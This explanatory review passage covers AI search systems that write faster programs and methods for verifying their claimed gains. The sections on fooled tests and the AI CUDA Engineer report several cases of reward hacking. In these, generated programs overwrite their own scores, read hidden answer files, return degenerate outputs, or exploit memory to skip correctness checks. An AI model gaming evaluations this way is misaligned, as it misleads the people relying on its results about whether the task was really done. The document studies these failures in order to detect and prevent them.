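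This result is relevant to the earlier dispute over whether reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. The trained model wrote programs far better than any the original model found in the same number of attempts. But TTT-Discover both trains the model and reuses earlier programs, while plain sampling does neither, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

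Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that discovery problems, by definition, require ideas beyond all existing human knowledge. The organizers of the TriMul competition, who served as their expert reviewers, described something more modest. They said that the winning program cuts memory traffic by merging operations, uses lower precision and leaves the large multiplications to a standard library. They considered this similar to what the best human programs do, but "executed on better." They added that the lower precision was within the rules but might cause trouble in full-scale use.

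TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve on the second autocorrelation inequality and only matched the known records for packing circles in a square. In a second programming competition, its entries were not reliably faster than the best human entry.

### Letting the model run the search

AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover both use human-written rules to choose which earlier programs to show the model. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose. The system is a coding agent with a database of every idea and program it has tried. The agent decides what to look up, runs its own experiments and submits a program when it judges the program to be good. When it stops making progress, it records its findings and ends its session, and a new agent continues with the same database but without the earlier conversation.

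AgentDiscover wrote programs for seven past AtCoder heuristic contests, which attract hundreds of programmers. Finding the best possible answer to these contests' problems is impractical, so entrants compete for the highest score. AgentDiscover's programs would have placed first in all seven. In one contest, the best human score was 566,997. TTT-Discover had beaten that score by 65 points, and AgentDiscover beat it by about 10,000.

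Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested other systems on five of the contests, using the same model, Claude Opus 5, and the same budget of $120 to $200 per contest. CORAL, like AgentDiscover, lets agents direct the search, while OpenEvolve and EvoX rely more on rules set in advance. The table shows the place each system would have taken in the original contest.

| Contest | OpenEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover | AgentDiscover, counting later entries |
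|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC006 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AHC012 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AHC015 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AHC025 | 37 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| AHC041 | 10 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is a fairer comparison with what people can do, because contestants worked against a deadline and some submitted better programs afterwards. AgentDiscover led in two of the five there. Entries to past contests are also public, so Claude Opus 5 may have been trained on the winning programs. That can't fully explain a score above all of them, but it could have given the search a very good starting point.

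AgentDiscover also reports better values than TTT-Discover on all three mathematical problems above: 0.38077 for the Erdős problem, 1.50274 for the first autocorrelation inequality and 0.96275 for the second. For the two inequalities, its agents could search the web, so they may have started from published records and the ideas behind them. TTT-Discover, by contrast, started from scratch on the first inequality.

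Each main result comes from a single run, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues warn against reading much into small margins. They repeated some experiments on individual parts of the system. In one, a second agent studied the transcripts of earlier sessions and wrote advice for the next one. The search with advice finished ahead of an otherwise identical search without it in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in two and finished behind in three. Running four agents in parallel saved time but gave no clear advantage for the same money.

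### How much does the search method matter?

Gupta and colleagues (2026), cited by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, compared 30 fixed search strategies with equal budgets. None was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems, and the complete OpenEvolve method came last. By contrast, every part of AlphaEvolve helped in DeepMind's experiments, but these covered only two families of problems, and a design can work well for matrix multiplication without having a general advantage.

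The TTT-Discover results support the same conclusion on one problem. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, taking the best of 25,600 samples, with no evolution, beat AlphaEvolve's record. It also beat OpenEvolve running the same model, though OpenEvolve's long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its answer. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, used a different design and matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

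Circle packing is now nearly useless for comparing methods. For 26 circles in a unit square, four systems, including TTT-Discover and the later version of AlphaEvolve, have reportedly reached a total radius of about 2.63598, which is probably the maximum or very close to it.

On other problems, the search method matters a great deal. In the contest AHC025, the same model would have placed 37th with OpenEvolve and first with AgentDiscover. Anthropic has a programming test in which the goal is to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles for $25 of model use, while the best of the four other systems reached 1,098 for $118.

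The stepwise calculation may explain why the results differ. In the Erdős problem, one program that applies a good optimizer can achieve most of the possible improvement, so a single lucky attempt may be enough. A fast program for a processor usually combines many separate improvements, each of which saves a measurable amount of time. In that case, a search that builds on earlier programs has a large advantage over independent attempts, but exactly how it chooses among those programs may matter much less.

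A stronger model helps, but these problems don't always need a very strong one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. It reached 1.50525 on the first autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better. That is much better than the human record and slightly better than AlphaEvolve's first result of 1.50530. The larger gpt-oss-120b reached 1.50287 with the same method. In the mathematical tasks, each program the model wrote could also run for up to ten minutes, so conventional optimization contributed much of the result.

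### What people supplied

People supplied part of the method as well as the problems for AlphaEvolve, although Novikov and colleagues say that a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the mathematical problems and advised on how to formulate them for the system. For some matrix sizes, the DeepMind team got better results by putting its own ideas into the starting program. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that researchers also suggested particular techniques in the later AlphaEvolve work, whereas they say they never intervened in the optimization in their own work.

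Reports differ on how much effort this takes. DeepMind's announcement says the team could set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Both can be true, because scientists' own problems may lack the exact measure of success that classic open problems often have. Davis had asked DeepMind to publish the human time and the number of attempts behind each result, including the failures, which would help settle the question.

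The evaluation function needs particular care because a search will exploit any mistake in it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues had to correct several evaluation functions used in earlier studies. The need to score thousands of programs automatically also limits what these systems can work on, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments.

The largest human contribution to the 48-multiplication method came long before AlphaEvolve. Strassen and his successors showed that finding a faster way to multiply matrices means finding weights that satisfy a fixed set of equations. AlphaEvolve started with that formulation and a working optimizer for it, then improved the optimizer enough to find weights that decades of specialized searches had missed.

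## Do the gains carry over to working software and to AI training code?

AlphaEvolve and its successors usually start from a small program and a precise way to score it. In a large software library, a programmer first has to find which of thousands of functions is slow, then speed it up without breaking the programs that depend on it. On average, models from 2025 were far behind experts at this, though several beat the expert's change on about half the tasks. When people have already isolated the problem and built a simulator for it, models have beaten published expert designs.

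### Speeding up real libraries

*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) collects 498 changes that programmers made to speed up nine popular Python libraries, including numpy and pandas. Each change provides one task, in which a coding agent gets a slow script and the library as it was before the change. The agent has three hours to edit the library so that the script runs faster. The library's existing tests must still pass, and on average about 54,000 of them run the code that the programmer changed.

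The score compares the model's speedup with the expert's, which is the same as comparing the script's running times $T$ after each change:

$$\text{SR}=\frac{\text{speedup}_{\text{model}}}{\text{speedup}_{\text{expert}}}=\frac{T_{\text{expert}}}{T_{\text{model}}}$$

If the expert made the script five times as fast and the model made it 1.2 times as fast, the score is 0.24. A model that breaks a test gets the same score as if it had changed nothing. No task can score below 0.001.

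The researchers tested 15 models, with one attempt per task. These are five of them:

| Model | Overall score (expert = 1) | Broke a test | Correct and faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.225 | 9% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 18% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 11% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 14% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.024 | 35% | 21% |

GPT-5.2 beat the expert on more than half the tasks, yet its overall score is about a seventh of the expert's. This is because the overall score is a harmonic mean:

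$$\frac{n}{\sum_{i} 1/\text{SR}_i}=\frac{n}{\sum_{i} T_{\text{model},i}/T_{\text{expert},i}}$$

If every script took one second after the expert's change, the experts' versions would take 498 seconds in total and Claude 4.5 Opus's would take about 2,213. A single task can dominate this total. The largest expert speedup in the collection is 249,000-fold, and a model that misses it gets the minimum score for that task, which counts as 1,000 seconds. Even if that model matched the expert on the other 497 tasks, its overall score would be only 0.33. The overall score therefore depends heavily on how often a model misses a very large improvement, and Opus's 0.225 doesn't mean that its typical change is about a quarter as good as the expert's.

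The models missed these improvements largely because they worked on the wrong functions. More than 68 percent of the experts' gains came from functions that the model never edited. The models also tended to stop at the first measurable speedup. When they fell short of the expert, they had typically used 30 to 50 of their 100 allowed actions.

In one pandas task, a comparison was slow because the library turned its results into general-purpose Python objects. The expert avoided that conversion and made the script 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the script 2.3 times as fast by adding a shortcut for data with no missing values. On a smaller problem, turning a column of data into a dictionary, GPT-5 mini made the code 1.98 times as fast, compared with 1.38 times for the expert.

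The comparison favors the experts in one way, because the collection includes only improvements that programmers found, not ones they missed and a model might have found. But the experts' changes are public, so the models may have been trained on later versions of the libraries that already contain the faster code. All 15 models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so their scores are a poor guide to what those systems can do.

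*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 722 pieces of code, including loops, parts of scientific programs and machine-learning models. The agents' versions ran up to five times as fast as those from automatic parallelizers, which are tools that divide a program's work among processor cores. When the researchers moved the agents' programs to a different machine, 93 to 99 percent of those not written for one particular device were still correct. The programs with the largest speedups on one machine also tended to have the largest on the other.

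That is good evidence that the speedups aren't specific to one computer. However, an automatic tool is easier to outperform than an expert, and the researchers had already picked out the code to improve, which is the step where the models most often failed when working on whole libraries.

### Renting cheap computers without missing a deadline

Computer systems research has many problems of this isolated kind, because a simulator can measure how well a new rule works. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, used OpenEvolve on 11 of them. Their best-documented case is about the cost of renting computers.

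Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, for 60 to 90 percent less than the normal price, but can take them back at any time. A customer with a deadline has to decide when to use a spot machine, when to pay full price and when to wait. Every switch to a new machine takes setup time.

The best published rule, Uniform Progress, came from an award-winning 2024 conference paper. Suppose a job needs 60 hours of computing and is due in 100 hours. Under the rule, it should complete 0.6 hours of work per hour, so after 50 hours it should have completed 30. If the job is behind schedule, it runs on a spot machine if one is available and on a full-price machine otherwise. If it is on schedule, it runs on a spot machine or waits for one. Once it moves to a full-price machine, it stays there until it is slightly ahead of schedule, to avoid switching back and forth.

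The weakness is that a job that has fallen behind must take every spot machine offered, even one that will soon disappear. If setup takes 12 minutes and the machine disappears after 15, the job gets three minutes of work done. A few such machines in a row can leave the job further behind.

OpenEvolve started from a simpler rule that uses spot machines until the deadline is at risk. In the first 90 rounds, the programs began to track how often spot machines had recently been available. By round 180, they had safety margins that grew when the supply was unstable. The best program, from round 389 of 400, can turn down a spot machine and wait for a more reliable one if enough time is left.

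The new rule met every deadline. Its savings were 7 percent higher than those of Uniform Progress on average, and up to 16.7 percent higher on individual traces (records of when machines were available). The search used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took five hours and cost less than $20. These figures exclude the time researchers spent preparing each problem, typically a few hours to a few days.

This is a useful improvement on an expert's published method, although tracking recent conditions and keeping a safety margin are familiar engineering ideas. The 7 percent may be slightly too high, because the final evaluation covered all the traces, including the 30 percent that the search used for feedback.

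Results on the other problems varied. One program placed AI models on processors at 18.5 percent lower cost than a published method, another only matched the best known cost of moving data between clouds, and a third compressed a model but left it with 14.2 percent worse perplexity than the existing method did. The paper is inconsistent about some of its largest gains. Its text reports a fivefold speedup over an unnamed AI laboratory's version of a program that spreads parts of a large model across processors, but its summary table reports a twofold speedup. It gives the improvement on a multi-region version of the spot-machine problem as 26, about 30 and 48 percent in different places.

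A year later, Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested AgentDiscover on five systems problems, including four from this study. It scored best on those four and reached the known optimum on the fifth. The other search systems used the same model, so the result again supports letting an agent direct its own search.

### A prefetcher that beat the contest winner

Simulating a new processor design can take more than a day, which makes it hard to test thousands of ideas. A 2026 framework called DuoDiscover deals with slow evaluations by having agents build faster approximate tests as they search. *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (Kon, Jain and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to design a prefetcher. A prefetcher is the part of a processor that guesses which data a program will need and moves it from main memory into a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip.

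They used the rules and simulator of the Fourth Data Prefetching Championship, a 2026 contest for human designers. The table shows how many more instructions the processor completed per cycle than with the contest's standard prefetcher and full-size caches.

| Prefetcher | Full-size caches | Half the last-level cache |
|---|---|---|
| Contest's standard design | 0% | −8.6% |
| BertiGO, the human winner | +3.5% | −4.9% |
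| ArchAgent v2, an earlier agent-based system | +3.9% | −3.8% |
| DuoArch-Nano, the new design | +9.2% | +0.9% |

Kon and colleagues say that the new design more than doubles the human champion's gain. A processor is about 5.5 percent faster with DuoArch-Nano than with BertiGO (1.092 ÷ 1.035), which is still a large difference for a contest in which the winner gained 3.5 percent. A processor with the new prefetcher and half the last-level cache also slightly outperforms one with the standard design and the full cache, which could free space on a chip for more cores.

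The search ran for about 13 days with Claude Opus 5.5. Agents tried an estimated 19,800 designs on their own quick tests, sent 1,521 to a slower set of simulations and put 22 through the full evaluation. Quick tests that covered 56 recorded programs ranked pairs of designs correctly 86 percent of the time, but those that covered six or fewer did no better than chance, so the slower simulations were essential.

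The agents also used the simulator to diagnose problems. To find data in memory, a processor often has to consult a table that is itself kept in memory. One agent altered its copy of the simulator so that these lookups took no time, and recorded programs from Google's servers ran 7 to 19 percent faster. It then found that keeping the table entries in the second-level cache sped the programs up by 2.2 to 8.3 percent, while keeping them in the last-level cache made almost no difference.

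The contest doesn't let a prefetcher control what a cache keeps. The agent got around this by making the prefetcher request table entries that were already in the cache. The cache then treats them as recently used and keeps them longer. This raised the design's score on the slower simulations by 1.24 percent. The agent had identified the problem itself, and its solution goes well beyond tidying up existing code.

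The gains don't seem to be specific to the programs used in the search. With the smallest caches, the design gained 14.0 percent on the 14 four-core workloads that the agents had used and 12.0 percent on the 469 they had not. But it started from a strong human design, and most of its parts belong to known families of prefetcher. The project's searches used more than 300,000 hours of processor-core time, which few contestants could get. All the results come from a simulator, and nobody has yet built the design into a chip.

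### Google's data centers and Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve's results inside Google do come from working systems. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. It also reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important matrix-multiplication routine 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

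The two figures for Gemini are consistent if the routine takes only a small part of the training time. If it takes a share $f$ of the total and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

With $s = 1.23$, a 1 percent cut in total time means $f$ is about 5 percent, so even an infinitely fast version of the routine would save only 5 percent. But on a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, saving 1 percent is worth far more than the search probably cost.

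Novikov and colleagues describe several more cases in DeepMind's May 2026 account of AlphaEvolve's uses. AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. In two days, it helped find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20 percent the extra data that Spanner, Google's main distributed database, writes to storage. Among outside customers, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger used it to make the training and use of its models of molecular forces about four times as fast.

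All these figures are self-reported, and the account includes no failures, costs or details of how anyone measured the gains. The customers' speedups are hard to interpret without knowing how well tuned their code already was. Google's decision to build the circuit into a chip is better evidence, because a faulty circuit would be very expensive to replace.

### Fifty-two times faster, but not twice the research

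Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a much larger speedup, about 52-fold, on a task in which the model has to make an AI training program run faster. The company says a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

The human figure is for one working day at most, and an expert with a month might get much further, so this doesn't mean that the model is 13 times as good as the person. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks when time was short and worse when it was plentiful. Progress since then has been fast. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 17 percent in October 2024 to 64 percent in February 2026.

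Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research. This finding is also self-reported, but it is consistent with the 52-fold speedup because making code run faster is only part of research.

Cheng and colleagues surveyed 31 doctoral students in computer systems about how they divided their time. Designing algorithms took 21.5 percent and evaluating them 20.1 percent. The remaining 58 percent went to work such as choosing the problem, building the test system and writing the paper. If a model made both designing and evaluating algorithms 52 times as fast, the formula above gives an overall speedup of only 1.7. Anthropic's researchers may divide their time very differently, but in any job, doubling the overall pace requires speeding up at least half of the work.

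### What a speed score leaves out

A faster program can be harder to maintain. Ma and colleagues found that models often sped up libraries with caches shared across a whole module, or by replacing a function for every program that used it. Experts tended to make smaller, self-contained changes that later programmers could build on more easily. Some of the models' changes worked only for data shaped like the data in the test script, and one skipped a calculation and returned its input unchanged. These observations come from reading the changes, and the benchmark does not score maintainability.

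A later benchmark, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), is meant to score some of this. Experts wrote its tasks, each of which combines two kinds of work in a codebase new to the agent. They also wrote rubrics that give partial credit but deny credit for changes a project's maintainers would reject.

These standards seem to separate models that score about the same on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE. Only 0.9 points separate Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but they are spread over 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE, where DeepSeek's model falls from third place to sixth. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, scoring and agent software, so code quality may explain only part of the wider spread. The comparison also doesn't show how any of the models would rank beside the experts who wrote the tasks.

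Security also needs its own tests. The agents that left out safety checks when similar code nearby lacked them still wrote programs that compiled and worked, and timing those programs would not have revealed the missing checks.

Speed scores also depend on someone having already chosen something worth speeding up. Ma and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash experts' improvements and asked it to write a test script that would reveal each one. In 47 percent of cases, the script showed no significant speedup. Gemini 2.5 Flash is old and fairly small, so newer models may do much better, but the task was also easier than finding an unreported slow part of a library.

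The same problem affects claims about discoveries made with little human help. *Q* (2026), a review by METR, which evaluates AI systems, points out that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. In the spot-machine case, researchers had already identified a costly problem, published a good rule for it and built the simulator that scored the new rule.

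## How can a real improvement be told from noise, copying or a fooled test?

Many of the reported gains are only a few percent, and careless measurement alone can produce a gain that small. Large gains need checking too, because some of the largest have come from programs that skipped the task.

### Timing the same program twice

Shypula and colleagues timed 500 programs against identical copies of themselves with Hyperfine, a standard timing tool. On average, one copy appeared to be 1.12 times as fast as the other. Among the top 5 percent of pairs, the apparent speedup was 1.91-fold. They found the same problem in the public collection that supplied their programs, where the recorded times made one program appear 2.44 times as fast as an identical one.

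The average speedup can exceed 1 even when the code has not changed. Suppose a program is equally likely to take one second or two, depending on what else the computer is doing. Dividing the time of one run by the time of another gives 1, 1, 2 or 0.5, and these average 1.125. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four ratios and takes the fourth root, gives exactly 1. Many benchmarks count every slowdown as a speedup of 1, which raises the ordinary average here from 1.125 to 1.25.

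Keeping the fastest of many programs inflates the apparent speedup further. The ratios in the experiment had a standard deviation of 0.36. If they followed a bell curve, the best of eight programs that were all exactly as fast as the original would appear 1.63 times as fast, and the best of 40 would appear 1.90 times as fast. A model that changed only the comments could therefore seem to nearly double a program's speed with 40 attempts.

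Shypula and colleagues avoided this noise by using a simulated processor, which took more than 42 million simulations, but a speedup on one simulated chip may be larger or smaller on a real one. On real machines, researchers can pick the fastest program from one set of timings, then discard those timings and time it again. Luck in the first set helped decide which program won, but it doesn't bias the second set in that program's favor.

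Scores other than running time have the same problem. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied searches for programs that answer competition mathematics questions by calling a language model several times. The searches kept whichever program scored highest when run three times on a small set of questions. The winners' scores fell when the researchers ran them ten times on the same questions. On new questions, the winners did worse than a simple program that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The researchers got a better result by giving every program a quick test and then retesting only the top fifth more thoroughly.

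### Programs that fool the test

Repeating a measurement doesn't help if the program has found a way around the task. While preparing their tests of AgentDiscover, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found three kinds of fault in evaluation functions from earlier studies.

Some scoring functions didn't check the whole answer. In one task, a program has to remove noise from a signal, but the evaluator never checked the length of the result. A program that returned only two points scored 0.926, while the best valid program scored 0.795. In another task, a program has to rearrange the rows of a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. A program that discarded the table and returned one long row over and over scored 0.994, while the best valid program scored 0.737.

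Other functions ran the program in the same process as the scoring code, so the program could change its own score. One program replaced a statistical function with one that always returned a billion, and received a score of 200 million. Another printed a score of a billion and stopped, and the evaluator accepted it.

The last kind of fault is a leak. One task asks for a way to spread parts of an AI model across processors before the next batch of work arrives, so the program must not see that batch. Some programs read the file that contained it, which raised their balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. Blocking certain words in the code didn't prevent this, because a program can assemble a file name from pieces. Other programs printed the hidden data, the agent read it in its feedback, and later programs had the answers built in.

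Farahbakhsh and colleagues fixed these faults by checking the contents of each answer, scoring it in a separate process and hiding both the private data and anything the program printed. But they left one flaw in place to keep their scores comparable with earlier ones. The signal task rewards smoothness so heavily that the true signal scores only 0.727. All five systems they compared scored higher, so a higher score on this task doesn't necessarily mean a better answer.

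### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of a fooled evaluator involves the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search system that Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It writes GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim of speedups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It also reported that a Twitter user who examined the kernels had found that some were bogus.

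Outside analysts could not verify the speedups that Sakana AI claimed for its "AI CUDA Engineer". According to an update in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

The tasks came from a benchmark called KernelBench. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes similar tricks. A kernel that does nothing can still pass if the evaluator looks for its output in memory that already holds the right answer. A model may also write a real kernel, never call it, and use an existing library function instead.

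That September, Sakana's researchers published a more careful study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a search system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they removed the flawed tasks. Some of the cheating kernels had apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times. In one type of flawed task, the right answers were tiny. If every correct value is about 0.00001 and the test allows an error of 0.001, a program that always returns zero will pass.

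A speedup of 1.49 is still useful, so the flaws had exaggerated a real gain. The difficulty is finding the false part without knowing every possible trick in advance. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, start from the hardware's physical limit:

$$T_{\min}=\max\left(\frac{\text{operations needed}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes to move}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

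If a kernel has to read six billion bytes and the processor can move three trillion bytes per second, the kernel needs at least two milliseconds. A reported time of half a millisecond means that the kernel skipped some of the work or the timing is wrong.

Most cheating kernels are not fast enough for this check to catch them, so Hari and colleagues also had a language model review each kernel against a description of the work it should do, and they rejected kernels that only called existing PyTorch functions. Without these filters, their reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times as high. The reviewer rejected 306 kernels from a version of their system that used GPT-5.2 and 113 from a simpler version that used the weaker GPT-5-mini. Once a model had found a shortcut, its later attempts tended to keep it.

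Lange and colleagues built three language-model reviewers to spot incorrect kernels, but the reviewers were right only 73 to 82 percent of the time. A person should therefore still read the winning program, especially if its speedup is surprisingly large.

The problem extends beyond kernels. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for measuring reward hacking, found explicit cases in both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes the same problem in a benchmark that compares agents with human experts at speeding up software, where a change can pass every test and still be a cheat.

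### Problems newer than the training data

A model can produce a correct and fast program because it saw that program during training, which researchers call contamination. The simplest precaution is to test the model on problems published after its training data ends. Comparing the model's results on older and newer problems can also show how much it gained from having seen the answers, but only if both sets are equally hard.

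Human results on the same problems help correct for any difference in difficulty between old and new problems. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of the old problems and 40 percent of the new ones, while people with no access to the answers solve 50 and 45 percent. The model's score fell by 20 points and the people's by 5, so about 15 points of the model's drop may be due to its having memorized answers to the old problems.

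Gideoni and colleagues' mathematics results show why this correction matters. The training data for their question-answering model, GPT-4.1 nano, ended in June 2024, so it could have included the 2024 competition but not the 2025 one. Taking the most common answer scored about five points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. Memorization could explain the drop, but the researchers think the 2025 questions were probably harder.

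The same study used dates more successfully to rule out copying in its search for better mathematical constructions. The training data for its Gemini 2.5 models ended in January 2025, several months before AlphaEvolve's results came out. A simple sampling method using Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of nine problems, and it can't have done so by remembering AlphaEvolve's answers.

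The 2025 informatics olympiad is a good test for memorization in programming because it ended only days before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. The model's gold-medal score therefore can't plausibly come from memorized solutions. Models did far worse in unfamiliar programming languages than in Python, but this is weaker evidence about memorization because those languages are also harder to use.

A contest held after Claude Opus 5's release would help show whether AgentDiscover's first places in past AtCoder contests owed anything to memorized programs.

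A new world record can't be a copy of a published answer, since none was as good. Once the record is published, later models can copy it. A model trained in 2026 may have seen AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres, so reproducing it would no longer show that a model can do better than its training data.

None of these methods rules out borrowed ideas. A new problem may have a solution that has been in textbooks for decades, and searches for copied strings of code will usually miss a known technique that has been written differently.

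### Weak opponents

The size of an improvement depends on what a researcher compares it with. On Anthropic's programming test, AgentDiscover's final program was about 154 times as fast as the simple program supplied with the task. But it was only 1.14 times as fast as the program from the best rival search system, taking 960 processor cycles instead of 1,098. Both figures are correct, but only the second is very informative about AgentDiscover.

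Some of KernelBench's PyTorch programs were needlessly slow. Removing an obvious inefficiency from such a program produces a large speedup that an engineer could have achieved in minutes. A comparison can also leave out a better method. Reports that AlphaEvolve had found a method with 48 multiplications left out Waksman's, which needs only 46.

Comparisons with people often depend on how long the people had. On the AtCoder contest AHC015, the search system CORAL would have placed fourth among the original contestants, but it drops to 57th when later entries are included. On AHC006, OpenEvolve falls from first to 13th. The longer list may instead favor people, since those who entered later could study the winning programs and may have used AI themselves. The fairest test would give people and models the same information and report how much time and money each used.

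Search systems should also be compared with simpler methods on equal terms. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system from Sakana AI, with plain best-of-k and with a method that prompts the model to write more programs after showing it a random selection of its earlier working ones. All three used Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts and $20 per problem. On nine mathematical problems, best-of-k matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the other simple method did so on six.

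ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so some of these results may be luck. On the 11-dimensional kissing number problem, the three methods found at most 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve found 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

That guidance can account for much of a result. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached the best known value in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them. With so few runs, a gap this large in favor of the hints would appear one time in five even if the hints had no effect. A problem called the uncertainty inequality provides clearer evidence. All the methods, including AlphaEvolve, had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the search covered more functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods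 reached 0.3482. That change, made by people, led to a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

### Fitting the scored inputs

A program can pass every test without cheating and still be much worse in ordinary use. Lange and colleagues note that KernelBench tests each kernel on only one input configuration. A kernel written for one matrix size may be very fast at that size and fail at any other. Their replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, varies the inputs and starting values. The smaller arrays in some of GPT-3.5's programs are a similar case.

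The remedy is to keep some inputs out of the search and report results only on those. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures the problem this way, by comparing the scores agents can see during a search with their scores on hidden tasks. In a similar check, the new prefetcher kept most of its gain on workloads the search had not used.

The number of hidden tests limits how sure we can be that a program is correct. A program that fails on a share $3/n$ of inputs has about a 5 percent chance of passing $n$ random tests. So if a program passes all 300 of 300 random tests, we can be fairly confident that it fails on less than 1 percent of inputs drawn the same way.

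The guarantee covers only inputs like those in the tests. A million random tests with inputs below 1,000 would never reveal the overflow in the C++ sum formula, so someone has to include unusually large inputs on purpose.

### Checking a claimed 30 percent

Suppose a company announces, "The model's routine is 30 percent faster than the best in its data." The routine counts how often each character occurs in a text of one billion bytes. It takes 77 milliseconds, while the best human program the company found takes 100. The model wrote 200 versions, and the company kept the fastest.

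1. **Time both programs again.** We run them alternately 100 times each and also time the human program against a copy of itself. If single ratios vary as much as they did in Shypula and colleagues' experiment, an average of 100 has a standard error of about 0.04. A new average near 1.3 supports the claim, provided that the identical copies come out near 1. If the new average is 1.05, most of the claimed gain was luck.

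2. **Make sure that the routine does the work.** We run it on a new text, score its output in a separate process and read its code. On a computer that can read 20 billion bytes per second, the routine needs at least 50 milliseconds, so 77 is possible. A time of 30 milliseconds would sink the claim, and so would code that remembers the counts from an earlier run.

3. **Try different inputs.** The claim gains support if the routine stays correct and about 30 percent faster on short texts, long texts and texts in other alphabets. It might instead be faster because it uses 32-bit counters, which overflow when one character occurs about 4.3 billion times. If the human program handles such texts, the two programs don't do the same job, and the company has to limit its claim to shorter texts.

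4. **Give the human program a fair chance.** We compile both programs with the same settings for the same processor. If the human program then takes 80 milliseconds, the model's lead shrinks to 4 percent. If it still takes 100, the lead is real for this pair of programs.

5. **Search the training data.** We look for other programs that do this job, including ones in other languages and inside larger libraries, and time those too. One that takes 70 milliseconds makes the claim false. If the search finds only a written description of the model's method, the routine still beats every program found, but the model may not have invented the method. If a thorough search finds neither, the claim is well supported.

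When the training data is secret, outsiders can complete the first four steps but not the last. They can search public code, and a faster program there would make the claim doubtful, although they usually couldn't prove that the model had trained on it. If they find nothing faster, the secret data might still contain a better program from a private project or another model. They also can't tell whether the model worked out its method or read about it. Unless the company lets an independent auditor search the data, outsiders can confirm only that the routine beats every program they know of.
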